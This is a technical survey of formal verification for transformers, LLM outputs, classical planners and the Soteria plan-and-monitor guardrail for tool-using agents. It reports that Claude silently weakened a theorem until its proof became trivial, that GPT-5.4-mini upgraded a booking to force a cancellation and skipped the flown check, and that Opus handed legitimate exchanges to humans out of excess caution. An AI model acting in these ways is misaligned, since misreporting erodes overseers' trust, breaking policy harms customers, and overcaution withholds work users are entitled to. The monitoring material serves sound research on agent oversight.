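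Researchers disagree about which operation makes proof so hard. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) blame softmax in *Vertex-Softmax*, which gives a fast way to calculate the best bound on softmax's output that the separate ranges of the scores allow. The best bound always sets each score to one end of its range. That leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K tokens, but sorting the tokens reduces these to K + 1. At one level of disturbance, the method raised the share of images they could certify from 20.3% to 77.8% for small networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, but only from 0.1% to 1.2% with all ten digits. On artificial test problems, the share certified was 18% with 4 tokens, under 1% with 16, and zero with 32 or more.

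*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, November 2026) proves that if the query is fixed, the exact worst case for an attention head (one of the units that perform this averaging) can be calculated in polynomial time, even with softmax, so softmax is not the main difficulty. If the query varies along with the keys, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens, so probably no efficient exact method exists. This fits the results of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, whose treatment of softmax was already the best possible for separate score ranges. They note that any tighter bound has to use the relations between scores, which those ranges discard. Ataei's method tracks these relations, and its bounds are typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's.

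### What transformer verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual neural network verification competition is a good guide to what the tools can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes its benchmarks. The transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers had to reduce the number of layers and attention heads and replace the usual normalization step with a simpler one. The competition includes larger networks, but the largest, with 138 million parameters, has no attention, and the larger ones with attention take only four or five numbers as input.

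| Work | Network | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | Image classifiers with 2 or 3 layers | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| Liu, Zhang and Zhao | Sentiment classifiers with 1 to 6 layers, including TinyBERT | The label stays the same if the vector for one word moves slightly |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Small image classifiers, most with 16 or 49 tokens | The label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly |
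| Ataei | Single attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model | The head's output moves by at most a calculated amount |

Even a modest language model with a billion parameters is more than 13,000 times the size of the competition's transformers. The properties are also much weaker than the airline's rule. A proof that one review stays "positive" when one word's vector moves slightly covers a tiny region around one sentence, whereas the airline wants a proof that covers every conversation a customer might start. Faster hardware will help with the size of the networks, but it won't extend a method for small regions to all inputs.

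### Proofs from understanding the network

A different approach is to find out how the network works and use this to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, training 151 tiny one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They examined the weights and found that the networks pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to.

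The researchers wanted to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs, a much broader kind of claim than local robustness. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and establishes an average accuracy of 99.92%. A shorter proof treats the network as three separate paths and examines only sequences with at most three different numbers. It takes about four million times less computation and guarantees 95.3%. Proofs that rely more heavily on the researchers' explanation of the network reduce the computation by another factor of about 16, but the best of them guarantees only 70.2%.

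The guarantee weakens because the explanation of the network is incomplete. Some of the unexplained part looks like noise, and when researchers don't know how the noise in different parts of the network combines, they have to assume the most harmful combination in the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key challenge. The errors already weaken proofs about a one-layer network that finds a maximum, so they are likely to be far worse in a deep language model.

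Later work reached larger networks by making narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that findings about what an attention head does on one input hold in a region around that input, at the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. The shape of the region matters. With sets of five paraphrased sentences, bounds over a region fitted to the paraphrases could distinguish two of BERT-tiny's heads, but bounds over a simple ball around the input could not.

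*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) certifies changes to a network that remove one skill and preserve others. For a toy network without attention, an exact solver finds the largest region in which the claim holds. The solver cannot encode the exponentials and division in softmax, so for a standard transformer the method uses CROWN's bounds instead. It then attacks the edited network to see how loose those bounds are. The true limit lies between the largest disturbance that CROWN can certify and the smallest one at which the attack succeeds. This is useful evidence about an edit, but it applies only near particular inputs, whereas compact proofs were meant to support claims about all inputs.

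### Randomness and long outputs

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, the surrounding program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats to build a reply. A realistic theorem about such a model would put an upper limit on the probability of a forbidden output. Some proofs about agents, including Khan's, avoid the issue by assuming that the same input always produces the same output.

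Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, apply model checking to the sampling process. Their tool, LLMChecker, starts from one prompt and treats every partial reply as a state. From each state it follows the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α, or until it has followed k of them. All the remaining probability goes to a single end state, where exploration stops. A standard probabilistic model checker then evaluates formulas such as

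P≤0.01 (F biased)

This means that the probability of eventually reaching a biased text is at most 1%.

The limits α and k are necessary because the number of possible texts grows quickly with length. With 5 candidate tokens at each step, 10 steps, roughly one short sentence, produce 5¹⁰ sequences, or about 9.8 million. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb found that for Gemma, a language model from Google, the three most likely tokens are enough on average to reach a combined probability of 90%. Three candidates at each of 10 steps produce 59,049 sequences, which are easy to search.

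But the search misses more of the probability with each step. If it follows exactly 90% of the probability at each step, it covers 0.9¹⁰ of the total after 10 steps, or about 35%. After 50 steps, which might be the length of one tool call with its inputs, it covers about 0.5%. Counting everything unexplored as a violation still gives a valid upper bound, but a bound of 99.5% is useless. To cover 99% of the probability over 10 steps, the search would have to follow 99.9% at each step, which usually means many more candidates. The result also applies to only one prompt, so this method is best suited to short outputs from a few important prompts.

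Testing takes much less work than any of this, and it can put a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

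That is reassuring for a single step, but agents take many steps. At a failure rate of 0.1% per step, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 independent steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The true rate may be much lower than 0.1%, or even zero, but 3,000 clean trials cannot show that. To show that a 1,000-step run has less than a 1% chance of failure, the testers would have to establish a rate of about 0.001% per step, which takes about 300,000 clean trials. They could instead test 300 complete runs of 1,000 steps, which takes the same number of steps but doesn't require them to assume that the steps are independent. The steps may not be, because a mistake that an agent writes to memory at step 10 can cause further mistakes at steps 50 and 500.

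These figures also depend on the tests resembling real use. A clean record with ordinary customers is weak evidence of how the model will respond to somebody searching for the one message that makes it misbehave. This is the main reason to want a proof even when testing is easy.

Randomness is a moderate obstacle. Mathematicians have good tools for proving things about random processes, and an operator can often make the output nearly deterministic by always choosing the most likely token. However, this does not reduce the number of possible inputs.

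### No formal statement of what the output should mean

A proof needs a precise claim, and nobody can write one for most of what a language model does. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) give the example of a program that classifies pictures of animals. The program is correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but proving this would require a mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and anyone who had that definition would probably not need the neural network.

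Researchers therefore prove properties that they can define, such as robustness. Bollig also mentions fairness, for instance that a network ignores sensitive characteristics when it decides on credit. These properties are useful but fall well short of correctness, since a classifier that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust.

Formal stand-ins for meaning have the same weakness. One example by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb measures bias by counting male and female terms. Model checking can calculate the exact probability that the count exceeds some limit within the part of the process it explores. But a text with balanced counts can still insult women, and a fair biography of Marie Curie would look biased.

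Großmann argues that the problem is worse for broad goals such as acting as humans intend. Somebody has to decide whose intentions count, find out what those people want, and keep up as their wishes change, partly under the influence of AI systems. Unless people fix the intention in advance, they can later call almost any bad outcome unintended. Großmann accepts that narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, can be explicit.

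No amount of computing power can prove a claim that nobody has stated formally. For example, there is no formal definition of whether the agent understood that the customer wanted a different date. Rules about tool calls can be defined formally, such as whether the agent called the cancellation tool before the flown-status tool, although translating the airline's written policy into logic takes care. For these rules, the difficulty of proving something about the model comes almost entirely from its size and the number of possible inputs.

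### Replacing the network with something simpler

Some researchers try to avoid the network's complexity by finding a simpler object that behaves the same way. Agarwal and colleagues convert a one-layer transformer into a *weighted automaton*. This is a machine that has finitely many states and a numerical weight on each transition, and that assigns a number to every text. Computer scientists have studied such machines for decades and know how to compare, combine and simplify them.

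Agarwal and colleagues convert attention into an automaton in two steps. They first rewrite it as a recurrent network, which reads the text one token at a time and updates a running total. (As printed, their construction divides by the normalizing total twice, but dropping the final division fixes it.) They then build a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text, a column for each possible ending, and the network's output for the combined text in each cell. If the full table has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are enough to generate all the others, then an automaton with d states can reproduce the network's outputs exactly. Otherwise the automaton only approximates them.

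The table is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, it has about 10 billion rows and as many columns. For models whose internals are secret, Agarwal and colleagues offer a statistical test that uses samples of a model's output to judge whether its distribution is close to an automaton's. But closeness is not enough for a strict safety rule. If the differences in probability over all texts add up to 0.01, one in 200 of the model's samples could still be a forbidden text that the automaton never produces.

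Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, start instead from a small programming language called C-RASP, which can count how often something has happened so far in a text and compare such counts. Other researchers have shown that transformers can learn what C-RASP programs express, and they conjecture that C-RASP captures everything that transformers can learn from short texts and apply correctly to longer ones. A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts opening and closing brackets, and accepts a text if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. For a single reservation, a similar program could express the airline's rule by rejecting the trace if a cancellation occurs while the count of clean checks is zero.

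Their method searches for a C-RASP program that fits a set of examples, making random changes and keeping the promising ones. It then translates the program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has good model checkers. The model checkers can test whether two programs accept the same texts, or whether one accepts only texts that the other accepts. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds for each benchmark. The checker is not guaranteed to finish, because even whether a C-RASP program accepts any text at all is undecidable in general.

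The benchmarks are small formal languages, such as balanced brackets, which are much simpler than English. The method also learns its program from examples, not from the weights of a trained language model, so a proof about the program doesn't apply to a network that learned the same task. The airline would have to run the program instead of the network to benefit from the proof.

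## What can already be proved about planning software that contains no language model?

Conventional planning software solves precisely defined problems with code that people can read, so researchers can prove things about it that they cannot prove about a large neural network. Machine-checked proofs have existed since 2018 for programs that check plans and since 2021 for programs that find them. Proving that a problem has no plan is much harder. All of these proofs have recently become easier to produce because AI can write most of them.

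### A planning problem small enough to check by hand

*Classical planning* means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, in a world where every action has a fixed effect. A state is the set of facts that are true. An action's preconditions are the facts that must be true before it can be taken. Taking the action deletes some facts, adds others and leaves the rest unchanged. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when it is taken and the final state contains the goal.

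Most planners read problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A *domain file* describes the kinds of objects and actions, and a *task file* lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain PDDL with a delivery truck. A small version needs three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
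|---|---|---|---|
| load(c) | truck at c, package at c | package at c | package in truck |
| drive(a, b) | truck at a, road from a to b | truck at a | truck at b |
| unload(c) | truck at c, package in truck | package in truck | package at c |

The truck and the package start in Paris, the only road runs from Paris to London, and the goal is "package at London". Take the plan load(Paris), drive(Paris, London), unload(London):

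1. The truck and the package are both in Paris, so load(Paris) is available. The package is now in the truck.
2. The truck is in Paris and the road exists, so drive(Paris, London) is available. The truck is now in London.
3. The truck is in London with the package inside, so unload(London) is available. The package is now in London, as the goal requires, and the plan is valid.

The plan drive(Paris, London), load(London), unload(London) fails the check at its second action, because load(London) needs the package to be in London and it is still in Paris. A plan can also fail at the end. In load(Paris), drive(Paris, London), both actions are available, but the package is still in the truck when the plan ends.

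A plan with branches, like the one for the airline's cancellation, needs a different kind of check.

### Why a plan is easier to check than to find

A proof can be about the planner, about a separate program that checks the planner's output, or about one particular answer. If the planner returns a plan, the plan itself is the evidence, but if it reports that no plan exists, it has to supply a *certificate*, which is evidence that a checker can test.

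Suppose the truck has 20 packages to deliver. The obvious plan has 41 actions (20 loads, one drive and 20 unloads), and a checker tests a few facts for each. The planning problem, however, has about 3.5 billion reachable states. A good planner uses elaborate shortcuts to avoid visiting most of them, and a proof about the planner has to cover every shortcut. If the checker is verified, people can rely on the plans it accepts without trusting the planner.

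The checker can't help when the planner wrongly reports that there is no plan, because it has no plan to check. Some certificates for this answer are short. If the road to London closes, the statement "the truck is in Paris and no package is in London" is true at the start, no action can make it false, and it contradicts the goal. This statement covers about a million reachable states. But Abdulaziz and Kurz (2021) point out in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* that classical planning has no succinct certificates in general unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which hardly any complexity theorist expects.

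### Checkers that come with a proof

The standard plan checker, VAL, is an unverified program in C++. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, wrote the first plan checker with a machine-checked proof. They defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a version of the proof assistant Isabelle, using 50 lines where the corresponding part of VAL takes 224. They then wrote a faster program for the same job and proved that, for every problem P and plan π,

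check(P, π) succeeds ⟺ P is well-formed and π is a valid plan for P

Someone who trusts Isabelle only has to read the definition, not the optimized program. They also have to trust the parser that reads the PDDL files.

The work exposed errors in the unverified checkers. VAL could accept a plan in which an action needs the fact P(OA, OB) when the state contains only P(O, AOB). These are different facts, but their letters are the same when run together. VAL also crashed on 111 problems from past planning competitions. The false acceptance appeared only in examples that Abdulaziz and Lammich constructed, not in the competition problems, so users could easily have missed it for years.

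Proving the checker correct slowed it very little. In most domains, both VAL and the verified checker checked every plan within a twentieth of a second. In one of the slower domains, the longest check took 1.3 seconds with the verified checker and 0.5 seconds with VAL. INVAL, an unverified checker written for clarity over speed, took 51 seconds.

*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extends the method to actions that take time and can overlap. Such an action has conditions and effects at its start and end, plus an *invariant* that must hold in between. In the paper's example, a lift door starts opening at time 0 and is open at time 1. A passenger can step in from 1.25 to 1.75 because the door is open throughout. If the passenger started at 0.5, the invariant would fail.

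They proved that their checker accepts exactly the valid plans. It agreed with VAL on every test and was always slower, but it never took more than a second. It spends some of that time computing with exact fractions. VAL instead requires a user-set minimum gap between conflicting actions, and it rejects valid plans if the gap is too large.

### Planners that come with a proof

Abdulaziz and Kurz verified the core of a planner that works by translating planning into logic. The user picks a maximum number of steps h, called the horizon. The program creates a true-or-false variable for every fact at every time from 0 to h, and for every action at every step. It then writes a formula with these parts:

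- **Start and goal.** The package is in Paris at time 0 and in London at time h.
- **Preconditions.** If the plan loads the package in Paris at step t, both the truck and the package are in Paris at time t.
- **Effects.** If the plan loads the package at step t, the package is in the truck at time t + 1.
- **No unexplained changes.** If the package is in the truck at time t + 1 but not at time t, the plan loaded it at step t.
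- **No conflicts.** Two actions that interfere with each other cannot share a step.

A program called a SAT solver searches for values that make the logical formula true. For the single package, it finds such values when h is 3 and none when h is 2. The action variables that are true make up the plan.

There are two main theorems. The first is that if a valid plan with at most h actions exists, some assignment of values makes the formula true. The second is that any plan the decoder produces from an assignment is valid. By the first theorem, if no assignment makes the formula true, there is no valid plan with at most h actions. To prove that there is no valid plan of any length, one also needs an upper limit on the length of the shortest plan, and h must be at least that large.

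This proof reduced performance much more than the checkers' proofs did. The verified encoder was about ten times slower than Madagascar, an established planner of the same type, and it often ran out of memory. In a logistics domain, the solver found plans from 358 of the verified encoder's formulas and from 986 of Madagascar's. But for at least 24 problems, Madagascar produced a formula with no solution although a short enough plan existed, a kind of mistake that checking plans cannot reveal.

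A planner from 2026 largely avoids the loss of performance. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, wrote a planner in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the proofs are about the same code that runs. It uses A\*, a search method that always explores the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to go. A\* finds a cheapest plan if the estimate h(s) is never too high. To prove this for every state, it is enough to prove two simpler facts:

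h(s) = 0 if s meets the goal

h(s) ≤ cost(a) + h(s′) if action a leads from s to s′

Along any plan, each action lowers the estimate by at most that action's cost, and the estimate ends at zero, so it cannot start above the plan's total cost.

An AI agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an estimate and its proof for each of 13 domains. In the lift domain, the estimate is 2w + r + f, where w passengers are waiting, r are riding, and f is the number of other floors the lift still has to visit for them. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger wants to go from 2 to 5, and another from 5 to 2. The estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan has 7 actions because the lift has to visit one of the two floors twice. The estimate is therefore one action too low, which is acceptable for A\*. Once an estimate is finished, the planner uses it for new tasks without any language model.

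On 900 competition tasks, LeanPlan found an optimal plan for 281 and Scorpion, a leading unverified planner, for 221. On 270 tasks in three new domains, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 67 and Scorpion for 51. The comparison somewhat favors LeanPlan, which used an estimate designed for each domain, while Scorpion works on any domain without such help. Still, a verified planner no longer has to perform worse than an unverified one. LeanPlan's theorems do not cover unsolvable tasks, so a report that no plan exists has no proof.

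*Generalized planning* aims for one program that solves every task in a domain. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), this program is a Lean function that takes a state and a goal and returns a plan. A theorem guarantees that any plan that is correct for the Lean version of a problem is also correct for the PDDL original.

### Proving that no plan exists

A proof that a planning problem is unsolvable can be more useful than a plan, because it can establish a safety property. If the "goal" is a state that must never occur, such as a lift moving with its door open, the proof shows that no sequence of actions can lead there.

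*Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* presents a Lean program that checks certificates another planner produces for classical problems. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025, revised November 2026) handles problems with durations. A verified program translates the problem into timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. TChecker, a fast unverified model checker, searches the automata and produces a certificate, which a verified checker tests. If TChecker makes a mistake, the verified checker rejects the certificate.

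Their central theorem is that if the problem has a valid plan, the automata can reach a state that represents the goal. So if the automata cannot reach such a state, there is no plan. The converse need not hold. If the automata could reach a goal state even when no valid plan exists, the system might fail to recognize some unsolvable problems, but it would never call a solvable one unsolvable.

The system proved 75 of 397 test problems unsolvable, with a limit of 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory for each. It ran out of time or memory on most of the others. Five unverified methods proved between 2 and 146, so the verified system was competitive, but proving unsolvability is still hard for all of them. In one domain, an agent in a dark cellar has to mend fuses by the light of matches. A person soon sees that the matches will run out if there are more than twice as many fuses as matches, but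 every method struggled to find this argument.

Despite the word "verified", the guarantee also assumes that several pieces of software work correctly, including the PDDL parser, Isabelle's core, the software that turns Isabelle definitions into a running program, and the *grounder*, which replaces placeholders such as c in load(c) with actual objects. Numerical quantities other than durations must be whole numbers.

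### Where a language model can be attached

A language model can translate a request into PDDL and leave the planning to a planner. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood tested this in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), using goals that video game testers had written informally. All six models translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The planner's guarantees still hold, but they apply only to the translated goal.

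The other option is to have the model propose a plan and let a checker accept or reject it. A verified checker will never accept an invalid plan, no matter how the model produced it, but the system is no longer guaranteed to find a plan when one exists. Both options need a correct domain file. If the airline's file omits the flown-status check from the preconditions of cancelling, a planner may produce a plan that skips the check, and a checker will accept it.

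The second option used to be unattractive because language models planned badly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues generated in eight competition domains, and GPT-4.1 solved 20. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with the planner Fast Downward and concluded that even the best did not plan robustly.

This has changed. In a 2026 revision of the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks without any tools, while the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 and LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204. The tasks were hard, with up to 477 blocks to stack in one domain. VAL checked every plan, including several with more than 200 steps and one by GPT-5 with 1,729. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what models can do now.

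Familiar words help some models much more than others. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved tasks to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. In its reasoning, Gemini often recognized four of the domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But in the four domains it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names.

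Results varied a lot by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On 45 tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the language models needed large computing clusters. The language models also are not guaranteed to find an optimal plan, and classical planners were still far better at finding one. For an agent that needs only a valid plan, a strong model with a verified checker is now a reasonable design.

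### The falling cost of proofs

Verified planners have been rare because proofs took so much work. Abdulaziz and Kurz's planner needed about 17,500 lines of proof for a generated program of about 1,200 lines. Two projects in other areas of software suggest how much of this work AI can now do.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, February 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to prove one stage of a compiler correct. With high-level human guidance, the model wrote about 7,800 lines for the proof assistant Rocq in about 96 hours. Experts had needed several months for a closely related proof, but they had to invent the technique, whereas the model had their finished proof as a template. Paraskevopoulou did not record how many hours of human attention the project took.

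Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) went further in August with a widely used compression library, in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*. AI agents proved that 27 functions make no invalid memory accesses as long as each function's stated assumptions hold. The proof for one 338-line C function is 183,268 lines long and took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. Many of those lines are repetitive, but probably no one would have paid people to write them. The study had no human-only project for comparison, so the saving in labour is unknown.

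The same change is happening in planning. Claude models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that Wang and Abdulaziz added to handle numerical quantities, an addition nearly as long as the entire proof for the 2021 planner. Verified planners were slow largely because researchers usually left out optimizations, each of which needed its own proof. Wang and Abdulaziz still think it most likely infeasible to verify a whole solver that matches the best unverified ones. LeanPlan's results suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for planners that people can tailor to a domain.

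As proofs become easier to produce, it becomes more important to read exactly what they prove. When Claude could not prove one part of the compiler theorem, it weakened the statement without saying so until the proof became trivial, and Paraskevopoulou discovered this only when a later theorem needed the original. An AI could weaken a theorem about a planner in the same way, for instance by dropping the guarantee that the planner finds a plan whenever one exists.

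Simple restrictions on the agents help. Shlyakhtun and colleagues barred their proof-writing agents from changing definitions or theorem statements, and required a person to approve every change to a specification. LeanPlan's agent can choose which assumptions its proof makes about a domain, so it could in principle choose one that no task meets. To prevent this, Pereira and colleagues reject any proof whose assumptions exclude a training task. Their system also rejects proofs that add axioms or skip steps.

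## How can a plan written by a language model be checked before it runs?

A classical plan checker can't handle the airline's agent because it requires every action's effect to be specified in advance, and a booking's age is unknown until the lookup tool returns. A checker for the agent's plan has to account for every result the tools could return. Soteria, which He and colleagues released in November 2026, checks the plan this way before the run and then guards the run itself. Its evaluation suggests that the guard prevents most of the violations, while the plan's main benefit may be guiding the agent's next step.

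### The plan format

Before an airline can use Soteria, a language model reads the written policy and tool descriptions and drafts formal rules, a contract for each tool (a precondition and a postcondition), and a library of standard procedures. A person then corrects the rules and contracts. For each request, the model writes a plan in a small Python-like language. He et al. call the plan a *guarded transition system*, a graph whose nodes, or *states*, are stages of the procedure and whose edges are *transitions*. Each transition performs at most one action, usually a tool call, and can have a *guard*, a condition that must be true before the plan may take that transition.

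Their example, "Cancel reservation RES123", starts with this plan:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | resv = Get-Resv(rid) | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | hrs = Hours-Diff(booking time, now) | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel-Resv(rid, reason) | DONE |

DONE ends the plan with the task complete, and NOT_PERMITTED ends it with a refusal. The plan respects the 24-hour limit, but it never checks whether the passenger has flown. (The full policy also allows later cancellations for business class, insured bookings and flights that the airline itself cancelled.)

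For each state s, Soteria calculates a formula Σ(s), the *symbolic state*, which describes every combination of values that the plan's variables could have there. A transition from s to s′ with guard g passes on

Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ (what the action guarantees)

where ∧ means "and". A tool call contributes its postcondition, and an assignment contributes the variable's new value. When several transitions lead to the same state, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". In the example, Σ(CHECK_RULES) contains the postconditions of the lookup and the time calculation, and hrs can still be any number that the tool might return. Σ(DO_CANCEL) adds hrs ≤ 24. One formula therefore covers bookings of every permitted age, and Soteria can build it without calling a tool.

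### Three checks and a failed proof

Soteria uses the verifier Dafny for its three checks.

**Tool contracts.** Wherever the plan calls a tool a with inputs v, the symbolic state and the guard must imply the tool's precondition Pₐ:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v)

If a payment tool requires a positive amount and the plan could pass it zero, this check fails.

**Progress** requires that some combination of values can reach each state and that at least one guard is true at each branch. The guards in the example are hrs ≤ 24 and "otherwise", so they cover every case. If the second guard were hrs > 48, a booking made 30 hours ago would leave the agent stuck, and Soteria would reject the plan.

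**Policy compliance.** For each tool that a rule mentions, the verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path, with their step numbers, inputs and results. It also records which tools' results contributed to each variable, so a rule can require that a refund amount comes from a reservation lookup and not from the model's imagination. These records exist only inside the proof. At the end of every path, the cancellation rule becomes this assertion:

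for every cancellation i there is a flown-status check j with step(j) < step(i), the same reservation, and result(j) = true

On the path to DONE, the log of cancellations has one entry and the log of flown-status checks is empty, so no such j exists and Dafny reports an error. The path to NOT_PERMITTED satisfies the rule because it contains no cancellation.

The model can repair the plan by inserting a state CHECK_FLOWN after LOOKUP, with the action ok = No-Flown(rid). The plan must also branch on the result, continuing only if ok is true and otherwise refusing, because without the branch it would cancel even when the tool returns false. Every path to DONE then has a check that returned true at step 1 and the cancellation at step 3 (the log counts from zero), so the assertion holds.

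None of these checks establishes that the plan is useful, and a plan that refused every customer would pass all three.

When a check fails, Soteria returns the error to the model, which can try again up to eight times. If no attempt passes every check, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan and a warning about the rules that remain unproved.

Long procedures are easier to verify in pieces. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the model writes a short plan that calls two *sub-plans* from the library, one for cancelling and one for refunding. Each has its own contract, and the cancelling contract guarantees that the reservation ends up either cancelled or, if the policy forbids that, unchanged. When Soteria verifies the larger plan, it uses only these contracts, not the steps inside the sub-plans. If a rule relates a call in one sub-plan to a call in another, this check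 can miss a violation unless the contracts mention the rule.

### Guarding the run

Even a fully proved plan guarantees nothing about an agent that ignores it. In Soteria's default mode, the language model sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive, but it may call any tool it likes. A monitor therefore does the following:

1. Before a call, it checks the tool's precondition against the actual inputs.
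2. It evaluates every rule that limits when the agent may make that call, leaving the call's result blank, and blocks the call if one fails.
3. After an approved call, it checks the result against the tool's postcondition. A failure ends the run, because the proof of the plan relied on that postcondition.
4. At the end of the task, it evaluates the "eventually" rules.

The monitor only has to compare recorded values, so it needs no solver and adds very little time.

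He and colleagues also describe a strict mode, in which the agent may make only the calls that the plan lists for the current state. Suppose the customer also asks about another reservation, RES456, and the model tries to look it up just before cancelling RES123. Strict mode blocks this harmless lookup, which the default mode allows. Strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and doesn't use the monitor.

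### What the evaluation found

The evaluation covers 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks. Toolathlon has 108 tasks, from which He and colleagues chose those about files, documents and the command line. They compared Soteria with four alternatives. The first gave the model the policy in its prompt and had no guardrail. The second, NeMo Guardrails, uses a language model to judge each proposed call. The other two, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, check formal rules during the run.

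Soteria broke no rule on any task with any of the four models. The best conformance among the alternatives was 93%. A task counts as a success if the agent completes it and breaks no rule. Each cell gives Soteria's success rate, then that of the best alternative:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% / 50.0% | 35.1% / 20.2% | 11.6% / 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% / 36.0% | 45.6% / 38.6% | 16.3% / 2.3% |
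| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% / 30.0% | 56.1% / 31.6% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 56.0% | 90.4% / 46.5% | 18.6% / 11.6% |

Soteria's monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that the evaluation uses to count violations, so for rules about what must come before a call, any monitor without bugs should score near 100%. He and colleagues wrote the 98 formulas with a language model's help, and they corrected some and added missing ones while auditing the results. The perfect conformance therefore means only that the calls violated none of the final formulas, which may differ from the policy the airline intended.

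The formulas catch problems that the benchmark's scoring misses. In one airline task, GPT-5.4-mini without guardrails upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it without checking whether the flight had already been flown. The benchmark gave full credit because the reservation ended up cancelled.

The gains in success are more informative. They are large for Opus on customer service, partly because Opus was too cautious without guardrails. In the retail tasks that required changing an order, it made the expected change only 57% of the time, and it passed 23 tasks to a human. In one, it made 11 calls to find the customer, order and replacement product, then transferred the customer instead of making the exchange. It completed that exchange with a plan that named the next step.

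Soteria's results on Toolathlon were much weaker. Opus with Soteria succeeded on 8 of the 43 tasks, compared with 5 for the best alternative. Without guardrails, Opus completed 13 but broke rules in 8 of them, so here the guarantee came with fewer completed tasks.

These figures come from a single attempt at each task, with the models at low reasoning effort. Higher reasoning effort might help the alternatives more than Soteria, which already gives the model a plan. He and colleagues repeated one comparison five times, using GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks and allowing only three retries for planning. Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's lead in success rate over a good monitor is therefore uncertain for that model, although Soteria's conformance was 100% in every run.

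Soteria cost more than running without guardrails in conversations, because the model writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Opus, the average airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without it, and the average retail task cost $0.64 with Soteria and $0.37 without it. Soteria was cheaper on Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, at $0.43 against $0.97, partly because the agent wasted fewer steps.

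### Which part of Soteria does the work?

He and colleagues added the components one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations, success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations, success |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13, 44% | 27, 32% |
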